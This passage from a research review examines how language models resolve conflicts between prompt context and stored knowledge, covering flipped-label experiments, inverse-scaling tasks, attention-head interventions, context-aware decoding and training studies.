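When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the contrary sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 points. The models that had followed the single sentence least often changed most. Qwen3-Base-8B, for example, went from 39% to 97%. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models followed the context between 90% and 97% of the time, so most of the differences between sizes disappeared. The three Ministral-3 Instruct models remained lower, at 71–76%.

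The researchers also inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the contrary sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this irrelevant text raised the rate of following the context from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage might have. When they put the same text before the contrary sentence, the rate was only 41%. But irrelevant text lowered the rate by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Base. Because the effect changes direction between models, it can't be a response to evidence. The gains from coherent passages in Pythia may therefore be partly due to length, though length is a poor explanation for gains in all 31 models.

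Stating the contrary sentence twice also had a large effect, making every Pythia model prefer the contextual city 85–97% of the time.

### Examples with flipped labels

Other studies put labelled examples in the prompt but reverse the labels, so that positive film reviews are marked "negative" and negative ones "positive". The model then labels new reviews, and researchers score its answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples perfectly should score 0%, while one that ignores them should do as well as usual.

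*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on six two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples of each class in the prompt. Flipping the labels in the examples reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy changed little and rarely dropped below 50%. The study concludes that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label.

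That conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers classed the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, as "small" on the grounds that its accuracy never fell clearly below 50%. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models, which differed only in size, are a better test, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. The instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance, but they were better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had therefore strengthened both the use of examples and the influence of familiar words' usual meanings.

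*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other models and again found that flipped labels affected larger models more, with or without instruction tuning. But the effect has no clear minimum model size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks, though other models gained more from additional examples.

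In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped examples, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the flipped label for 52–53% of reviews, which is about chance. The paper presents an "override rate" of exactly zero as proof that small models can't learn flipped labels, but it counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. Accuracy on reviews dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one example and by more than 40 after eight, so more examples might have led the model to give the flipped label clearly more often than chance.

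The labels' familiar meaning doesn't disappear with more examples either. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even when given as many examples as the test allowed.

### Redefined symbols and altered quotations

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. Three of the winners closely resemble a knowledge conflict.

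- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. The prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the model has to choose between 4 and 3.
- Memo Trap asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to prefer "heavy" to the usual "fonder".
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".

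People agreed with the intended answers on every sampled item. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it scored at or below chance. On Memo Trap, performance fell steadily with size in most families, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in some models trained to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues attribute these declines to a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on memorized text and less on the prompt.

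Memo Trap has an acknowledged flaw. A model that chose "fonder" might have gone on to write a longer sentence that did end in "heavy", as instructed.

After the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on the tasks. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For each task, the middle prompt added a solved example, and the last added the same example with its reasoning written out.

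| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Standard | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine | Example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap | Standard | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | One example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap | Example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

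With the standard prompt, Memo Trap scores recovered slightly in the largest model but stayed below chance. Resisting Correction scores also recovered, from 72.8% at 8 billion parameters to 82.7% at 540 billion, but remained below the smallest model's 92.6%. Redefine scores kept declining.

A single example nearly removed the decline on Redefine. Written reasoning helped the larger models, especially on Memo Trap. The smallest model's very low scores with reasoning are weak evidence about memory, because in those tests the models had to write out an answer in a set form instead of choosing between two options.

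Larger PaLM models therefore followed the prompt more than smaller ones when the labels were flipped, but less on Redefine. The models' training can't explain the difference. The number of examples probably can, since the label test supplied 32 and the standard Redefine prompt supplied none. In the capitals test, too, size mattered much less once the prompt contained more than one bare sentence. Larger models seem to need a clearer signal that the prompt is meant literally, and to follow the prompt well once they have that signal.

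### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model might use its written steps to detect a conflict or to recall more of what it has learned.

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave six models up to 50 short sentences from Wikipedia about a topic and asked them to write about it. They measured what share of each response the supplied sentences supported. For most models, the share in English levelled off at 70–75%. For the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-235B, it reached only about 55%. All six drew more on the early sentences than on the later ones.

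These sentences were true, so a low score shows only that a model added material of its own. A smaller test on 20 topics introduced conflict by swapping the names of people and places.

| Model | All sentences true | All sentences false | True half first | False half first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
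| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| o3 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 |

False sentences lowered the reasoning models' scores by only 2 to 3 points, compared with 11 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the test gives no evidence that reasoning made models more suspicious of false context. But the test was very small, and o3 scored 6 points higher when half the sentences were false than when all were true. That difference is hard to explain except as noise, and it is larger than the 2 to 3 point drop.

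The paper's abstract also says that asking an ordinary model to reason step by step makes it use the context less, but the effect depends on the measure. In Llama 3.2 90B, such prompts raised the share of the response that the context supported, but they also made responses much shorter, often by more than half, so the model covered less of the context.

The 31-model study can't show whether reasoning helps models handle prompts that contradict what they have learned, because it cut off every answer after ten tokens, which left the Ministral-3 Reasoning models no room to reason. But the failures of o4-mini under the Verify prompt and of GPT-5 Thinking on contrary suppositions give some reason to doubt that reasoning helps.

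### The newest models

A limited search found no experiment that gives a model released since mid-2026 a prompt contradicting facts it has learned. The coin-toss study included Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, but a series of tosses does not contradict anything a model has learned. The newest model tested directly on factual conflict is GPT-5.5, in Jeripity Venkata's May 2026 preprint.

GPT-5.5 almost always accepted a bare contrary sentence. Its developer does not publish its size, but it very probably has far more than 32 billion parameters, and anyone extending the +0.53 correlation to a model that large would have expected more resistance. Different questions and formatting may explain part of the difference. To find out, researchers could first check which capitals each current assistant knows, then run the capitals test in its normal chat format, with several wordings and enough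 room to reason.

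## Experiments on the network's internal activity and on decoding

When a model gives its stored answer even though the prompt contradicts it, the reply alone doesn't show why. The network may have recalled the stored answer strongly, or recalled it weakly and blocked the answer in the prompt. To find out, researchers change one part of the network while it runs and check whether the answer changes. This requires access to the model's parameters, so the experiments use open models, most of them small.

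### How two answers compete

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each of its layers adds something to every list:

list after a layer = list before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each list.

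The attention output comes from several attention heads. Each head weights the earlier tokens and carries information from them to the current one. The feed-forward part works on each token's list separately, and earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge there. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

Suppose the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Some attention heads carry "London" from the first sentence to the final token. Other heads carry information about Poland, including facts that the feed-forward layers have added, such as its real capital. Both kinds of heads add to the same sum, and the model outputs whichever city has the higher score.

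Because the contributions are added together, researchers can convert any one of them into scores. If a head adds 2 to London's score and 0.5 to Warsaw's, it favors London by 1.5. Researchers can also convert the running sum after each layer, as if the network stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on the capitals test and found that in every model family the two cities' scores separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The logit lens can mislead, especially in early layers. It also can't prove that the answer depends on a particular head, because later layers may cancel what the head adds.

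### Scaling a single head

Yu and colleagues looked for influential heads among the 384 in Pythia-1.4B. They took 100 prompts on which the model gave the stored capital and 100 on which it gave the one in the prompt, and calculated which city each head favored. They chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the strongest candidates. They then multiplied a head's output by a constant while the model answered. A constant above 1 strengthens the head's effect, 0 removes it, and a negative constant reverses it.

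Multiplying the memory head by −0.7 raised contextual answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut stored answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the model's tendency to give the stored answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. Strengthening the memory head raised stored answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because the feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge.

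The name "memory head" is too broad, because the words this head promoted most strongly were largely geographical. When the researchers applied the same change to CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, both stored and contextual answers became less common and invalid answers became more common.

### Heads that block the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested models on 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the answer stated in the prompt (here, Google) 96% of the time and the answer learned in training (Apple) 4% of the time. Pythia-6.9B gave the learned answer 30% of the time.

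Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the heads' total contribution against the contextual answer. These two heads gave most of their weight to "Google", not to "iPhone", and they lowered Google's score rather than raising Apple's. Removing both heads reduced stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying the weight they gave to the contextual answer by five instead raised stored answers to about 50%, as did the same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B.

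When GPT-2 answered "Google", the answer alone could not show whether the network still contained the information about Apple. Changing two attention weights was often enough to make it answer "Apple", so the information must still have been there. Removing the heads shows that most of the few stored answers GPT-2 gave depended on them. Strengthening them fivefold shows that they can control the answer, but not that they usually do, because the network may never reach that state by itself.

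Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts that the model completed correctly without the contrary sentence, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main result held when Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, with stored answers still rising from 5% to 46%.

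Another fault, which is harder to repair, is that a model can often copy the supposedly stored answer from the product's name. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and the product's name often included the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made stored answers outnumber contextual ones only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms, so much of the effect may come from the model choosing between two names in the prompt.

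Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). GPT-2 then gave the stored answer on about half of the prompts without any change to the network, so rewording achieved roughly as much as the intervention had. When they also strengthened the two heads, contextual answers fell from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329, but stored answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining 1,403 prompts produced neither, so blocking the copied answer doesn't guarantee that the model recalls the stored one. The paper's figure of 94% for stored answers excludes these prompts; with them included, it is 64%.

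### Following a capital through the network

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the model produces each answer. They knocked out selected layers by setting their output to zero, then measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. In GPT-2 XL, knocking out feed-forward blocks reduced that likelihood mostly in the early layers, while knocking out attention reduced it mostly in the middle and late layers.

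The researchers then stopped the final token from drawing on particular words. The results suggest that the final token first receives what the question asks for (a capital), then the country, and only later an answer. When GPT-2 XL gave the stored capital, blocking the false city in the contrary sentence made that answer more likely, as expected. But blocking the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely, so the contrary sentence was also helping the model recall the stored answer.

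Another prompt stated both the true capital and a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time, and the knock-outs indicate that it copied the name from the true sentence instead of recalling it. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that the true sentence had strengthened the model's memory. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may also have copied from the text when they returned to their stored answers after reading a supporting passage, but nobody outside OpenAI can run this test on them.

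To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used path patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace the false capital with a meaningless placeholder, run the prompt again, and record the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its first recording, except one head, which gets its output from the second.

If the false capital loses probability relative to the true one in step 3, that head was contributing to the false answer. All the other heads stay fixed, so they can't distort the measurement.

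The researchers then removed attention heads to change which answer the models gave. On questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged across eight models with at most 13 billion parameters. Removing memory heads raised the average share of contextual answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. By comparison, when GPT-2 XL was prompted to answer from memory, its share of stored answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%.

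Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also made the models give stored answers more often for other facts, though the effect was uneven. For questions about continents, the share of stored answers rose from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama 2 7B but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether removing the heads harmed the models' other abilities. A head that carries information about capitals may have other uses, so removing it for every prompt is a crude way to fix one kind of error.

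### Heads that change roles

Calling a head a "memory head" or a "context head" implies that it always supports the same source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested this on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, by replacing the single contrary sentence with a coherent passage making the same kind of claim. The table shows how much removing each of the four strongest memory heads changed the probability of the contextual answer.

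| Head (layer, number) | One contrary sentence | Coherent contrary passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context was one sentence, removing any of the four heads helped the contextual answer, so all four had been suppressing it. With the passage, removing either of the last two heads hurt the contextual answer, so those two had switched to supporting it, even though the model was still answering questions about capitals.

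With a coherent passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Surprisingly, removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

The paper explains both findings with a two-layer model that can copy from the prompt and recall facts. The head in its second layer copies when the first layer supplies information about which token followed which, and otherwise recalls the fact. A researcher who tests each head separately will find that both support the context, and may remove both. But with only the first head removed, the second would give the stored answer that the researcher wanted, and removing both loses that answer.

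The proposed remedy, Just Run Twice, avoids this by measuring the heads before any of them has been altered. The researchers first choose about five heads using only four examples. They keep a head only if scaling it helps or does no harm in all three conditions, which are no conflict, one contrary sentence and a coherent passage. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally while the program saves the outputs of those heads. In the second, the program adds a scaled copy of the saved outputs, using a positive scale to strengthen a head and a negative one to weaken it.

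The main results cover three models and six kinds of fact. With coherent false passages, the models originally gave the stored answer less than 0.5% of the time on average. Just Run Twice raised this to 73–85%, compared with 53–74% for a single-run version and 39–55% for the method of Jin and colleagues. Accuracy without any conflict rose slightly.

Every contrary passage in these tests was false, so these figures don't show that the models had become better at rejecting falsehoods specifically. Someone has to choose in advance whether to steer the model towards its memory or towards the prompt, and a model steered towards its memory would presumably reject a genuine update too.

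The method can also steer a model towards the context. It raised average scores on five tests of this from 35–45% to 66–67%. Much of the gain came from tasks like Memo Trap, where the model has to end a familiar saying with an unusual word. On Natural Questions passages with one entity replaced, two of the three models did almost as well with context-aware decoding, a simpler method that doesn't alter the network.

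### A single direction, and a test on deprecated code

Researchers can add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the running sum instead of changing individual heads. Adding more or less of it should move the model's answers further one way or the other.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies a direction in a model's internal state that controls how much the model relies on its context. Its experiments use pairs of prompts that are identical except for one instruction. Both contain the same contrary sentence and the same question, but one tells the model to follow the context and the other tells it to follow its prior knowledge. Any difference in the internal state must therefore come from the instruction, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between prompts with different facts or passages. But a direction found this way represents a choice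 the user has already made, and it can't be used to determine whether a source should be believed.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied conflicts in which the prompt doesn't say whether to follow the context or what the model has learned. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters write short Python programs. They then told each model that a function or operator it had used "has been deprecated and removed" and asked for the program again. If the new program avoided that function or operator, they counted the model as following the context.

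All three models usually kept using the removed item, though the larger two avoided it more often than the smallest. When the prompt also named a replacement function, the largest model often used both the old function and the new one. Programs that switched to the replacement were correct less often than programs that only avoided a removed function. The 8-billion-parameter model went against the prompt even more often on capitals, giving the answer it had learned 99.1% of the time after a plain sentence that contradicted it. It mostly followed the prompt on Olympic gold medalists, which it had probably learned less well.

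To detect conflicts, Bae and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the running sum as the model begins its answer. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. Probes trained on factual questions and tested on code stayed near 50% accuracy, which is chance, in all but a few layers. The highest accuracy in this test was 80.65%, in the largest model.

The paper's abstract cites that peak as evidence that sufficiently large models represent knowledge conflicts as such. Its main text concludes that they have no strong general representation of conflict, though signs of one appear as models get larger. The main text's conclusion is more convincing, because picking the best of many layers exaggerates how well a probe would do on new data.

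The researchers then built a direction from the average difference between prompts with and without a conflict, and used it to steer the answers. Success was the share of answers that switched to the desired source, out of those that had not already come from it. Steering the answers was much harder than detecting a conflict, with overall success ranging from 0% to 23.1% depending on the task and the model. A direction learned from factual questions switched 12.6% of the largest model's answers about code. The abstract describes 12.6% as the improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is the success rate itself.

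### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step that turns the network's scores into text. Shi and colleagues proposed context-aware decoding in 2023 as a way to make models follow the prompt more closely without retraining them. The model scores each possible next token twice, with the context and without it, and a formula combines the results:

new score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

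The constant a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The table shows a worked example with a = 0.5.

| Answer | Score with context | Score without context | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 |
| Stored | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.3 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.95 |

Ordinary decoding would choose the stored answer, which scores 2.3, over the contextual answer, which scores 2.0. The new formula chooses the contextual answer because the context had raised that answer's score by 3 points and lowered the stored answer's score by 0.7.

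In the odds account, context-aware decoding counts the evidence from the context one and a half times. Without the context, the odds in this example are about 55:1 in favor of the stored answer. The context multiplies the odds of its own answer by about 40, which is not quite enough to overturn them. Context-aware decoding raises that factor to the power of 1.5, making it about 257, so the odds become about 4.7:1 in favor of the contextual answer.

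An ideal reader would do this only if the model habitually gave its passages too little weight. The formula doesn't account for whether the passage is true, so it strengthens a hoax as much as a correction. Jin and colleagues add that the method can't directly strengthen the stored answer. A negative a would weaken the context's influence, but at a = −1 the formula returns the score without the context, which a user could get by deleting the passage.

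The method also does not always make models follow the context more often. In tests reported in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, it raised the average score for following the context by 6 to 8 points in each of the three models, but one model's score on questions about the history of science fell from 29.9% to 16.9%.

Adaptive versions replace the fixed constant with one that depends on the case. AdaCAD, for example, changes the probabilities little when the passage agrees with the stored answer, which prevents needless distortion. But a hoax can change the probabilities as much as a correction does, so Pham Van and Tran added their estimate of how often a setting's contexts are right.

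### From small open models to current assistants

Dotsinski and colleagues also tried the interventions of Ortu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B but much newer. They found one head that contributed strongly to the contextual answer, while contributions to the stored answer were spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that contributed most to the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer, and the researchers could not explain why.

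Newer models may spread the work over more heads, or the logit lens may fail to find the important ones. The success of Just Run Twice, which was tested on six models including Llama 3 8B, somewhat supports the second explanation. That method chooses heads by changing them and observing the effect, whereas Dotsinski and colleagues chose heads by their scores. But the two studies also used different prompts and facts, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

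Most of these experiments used models without chat training, and Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of extending their conclusions to chat-trained models. Chat training may make a model treat a user's claims differently from its own text. Many of the tests also required a single-token answer, whose score a researcher can follow from layer to layer. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers, and it could resolve the conflict at any point in them. Changing a few attention heads at the final token of the prompt might then have little effect, or the model might correct the odd result as it continues. The companies that run the leading assistants could test this because they have the models' parameters.

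## Training experiments

Finished models differ in data, size and post-training at the same time, so comparing them rarely shows why one relies on the prompt more than another. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these factors at a time and measure its effect.

### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Instruction tuning trains a model on sample requests paired with good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this training improves the model's use of its prompt only at first, even though many of the requests come with a table or an article to work from.

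They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they tested how often each model gave the prompt's answer when the prompt contradicted its stored knowledge. One test used 400 questions about passages written by ChatGPT, such as a story in which an earthquake destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. Another used altered biographies of 500 real people, and a third was Memo Trap, the task with the misquoted sayings.

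During tuning on TULU, Llama 2's context-following rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On the ChatGPT passages alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. On Memo Trap, the rate peaked well before the first pass through the training data ended. The other models and datasets showed the same rise and fall. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the drop.

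Meanwhile, the average score kept rising on four standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a reading test with true passages. A developer who watched only these scores would have missed the decline, because a model can often answer a question about a true passage from memory.

### Which examples cause the fall

New facts learned during tuning do not seem to fully explain why the model relies less on context. Goyal and colleagues removed the Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals, about 5% of the total, and the model's reliance on context still fell when they tested it on capitals.

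Another possibility is that too few training examples need the context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples are rare in three instruction datasets, and suggested that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. But when Goyal and colleagues kept only the Alpaca examples that came with a context, about 30% of the dataset, the drop remained. It also appeared when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

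Their own explanation is based on whether the context adds anything the model hasn't already learned. Suppose one training passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and another says the same of Einstein. The model has no earlier information about Emmy, so it needs the first passage to name her instrument, but it can name Einstein's from memory.

Training changes the parameters most where the loss, a measure of error, is steepest. Say the model initially gives "violin" a probability of 5% for Emmy and 50% for Einstein. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, it is 3.0 for Emmy and 0.7 for Einstein, so the Emmy example dominates and pushes the model towards reading the passage. Once the model gives "violin" 95% for Emmy, the loss on her example is only 0.05, and the example has little further effect. The model can still improve on Einstein by using what it has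 stored about him, and this gradually shifts its attention from the passage back to the name in the question.

Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. They also showed that training can store the fact about Emmy, which makes a previously useful example redundant.

To test the explanation in a full-sized model, the researchers removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context. Reliance on context then barely fell on Alpaca and not at all on SQuAD. The smaller dataset can't be the whole reason, because keeping only the Alpaca examples with a context had removed far more data, and reliance still fell. However, the filtered Alpaca data also led to lower benchmark scores than the full set.

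### A training world of invented people

Before instruction tuning, a model learns from a huge amount of ordinary text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this stage in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a date of birth, a birthplace, a university and a subject of study.

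When each document mentioned a fact only once, the model learned to recall the facts but not to use a passage about someone new. In a second version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The second paragraph about a person repeated facts from the first, so the model could take them from the first paragraph instead of recalling them. It learned to do this first and learned to recall the facts later. But whenever a passage contradicted a fact the model had learned, the model followed the passage, however confident it was in the stored answer.

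Kim and colleagues call this over-reliance, but trusting the passage was the right policy during training. The paragraphs never contradicted each other, so whenever a passage disagreed with the model's memory, the memory was wrong.

They then put errors into 1% of the facts in the first paragraphs. This time the model's preference shifted towards stored answers as its recall improved, as the odds account predicts. If memory is right 90% of the time and the passage 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds in a disagreement are 11 to 1 in favor of the passage. If memory is right 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favor of memory.

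The errors also made the model much worse at answering questions about people who were not in its training text, even when it was given a passage that contained the answer. Kim and colleagues largely prevented this by making some people far more common in the training text than others. Using the context then continued to help the model with the rare people. The table shows accuracy at the end of training on passages about new people.

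| Error rate | All people equally common | Skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When trained on the skewed distribution with 1% errors, the model came to prefer its stored answers for the most common 5% of people and the passage for the rarest 5%. Skew without errors did not produce this pattern. So the link between popularity and resistance found in finished models may come partly from training text that repeats itself, is occasionally wrong, and mentions some things much more than others. Heavily cleaning the training data could weaken this link.

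The evidence from real models is only correlational. Checkpoints saved during training show that Pythia models also learned to use context before they could recall facts well, and that they relied less on the prompt and more on stored answers as training went on. This shift was stronger in the larger models.

### Two studies of the same tuning data

Kim and colleagues also compared two models before and after tuning on TULU. The context-following rate rose from 5.3% to 77.7% for Pythia-6.9B and from 38.9% to 71.6% for OLMo-7B. This looks like the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found, even though they also tuned Pythia-6.9B on TULU.

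The two results can both be right, since comparing only the start and end of tuning would miss a peak in between. Even in Goyal and colleagues' study, Llama 2 rose from 30% to 35% overall. The drop they report is from the peak, so it doesn't show that instruction tuning leaves models less faithful to context than they were before it. Still, a net gain of 5 points is much smaller than a gain of 72. The studies used different questions and prompts, and nobody has measured the changes throughout tuning with both sets.

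### Training on altered and irrelevant passages

The first training remedy added passages with one entity replaced to the training data. Two studies from 2022 added passages that don't answer the question, so that the model could not succeed by always copying from the passage.

In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022), Li, Rawat and colleagues wanted a model to answer from a passage when it was relevant and from its stored knowledge when the passage was irrelevant. In *DisentQA* (2022), Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from its stored knowledge. The table applies both schemes to a DisentQA example that asks what country borders both Belarus and Romania.

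| Passage in the training example | Answer that Li and colleagues train | Answers that Neeman and colleagues train |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine borders seven countries, including these two | Ukraine (from context) | Passage: Ukraine. Memory: Ukraine |
| The same text with "Brazil" for "Ukraine" | Brazil (from context) | Passage: Brazil. Memory: Ukraine |
| A text about an Indian epic | The model's own closed-book answer (irrelevant context) | Passage: unanswerable. Memory: Ukraine |
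| None | The model's own closed-book answer (empty context) | Passage: unanswerable. Memory: Ukraine |

Li and colleagues trained two T5 models and three sizes of PaLM, then tested them on passages altered to contradict facts that all five had known before this training. After it, the largest PaLM followed the altered passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and did about as well on unaltered ones. It also ignored irrelevant passages six times as often.

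Better training passages provided some of the benefit without any false ones. Longpre and colleagues had also found that better passages helped. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which many passages don't support the expected answer, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed altered passages 15% of the time. Removing the noisiest collection of questions from the training data, without adding any altered passages, raised this to 52%.

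The test with irrelevant passages checks only that the answer's words don't come from the passage. When asked how British art has survived in Normandy, the model answered "In museums", and the paper presents this as a success. The answer could be a guess, so the test measures resistance to distraction but not accuracy.

Neeman and colleagues tested true and altered passages separately. The table shows how often their 11-billion-parameter T5 gave the correct answer from the passage, and how often it declined to answer from a random passage.

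| Training examples | True passage | Altered passage | Declines on random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| Ordinary and altered | 80.7% | 79.6% | – |
| Ordinary and unanswerable | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All three | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| All three, with two answers | 78.1% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Training on the full mixture raised accuracy on altered passages by 18 points and lowered it on true ones by about one point. Only this mixture taught the model to recognise a random passage as useless.

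Giving two answers shows the user when the passage and the model's memory conflict, which is more helpful than silently choosing one. The model trained on the full mixture gave matching answers for only 18.5% of altered passages, compared with over 90% when either the altered or the unanswerable examples were left out of training. But the answer "from memory" still depends on the passage. For a question about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model's memory answer was Scott Disick when the passage named Jonathan Cheban, but changed to Kanye West when the passage named Jason Momoa.

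### Rewarding the passage or the truth

*Context-DPO* (2024) trains on preferences instead of single correct answers. DPO, short for direct preference optimization, takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. For the altered passage about Brazil, the preferred response would be "Brazil" and the rejected one "Ukraine". The loss is

loss = −log σ( b × [ log(preferred, new / old) − log(rejected, new / old) ] )

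where "new / old" is a response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and b controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If "Brazil" becomes twice as likely and "Ukraine" half as likely, the loss with b = 1 falls to 0.22. Nothing in the formula depends on which country really borders Belarus.

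Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), instead aims to teach a model when to rely on the passage and when to rely on its stored knowledge. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the true answer is rewarded, training should push the model towards "Ukraine" when it sees the Brazil passage, and towards the passage when the passage corrects a stored error. The paper reports better resistance to misleading context and "competitive" results on ordinary retrieval tasks, which could include a small loss.

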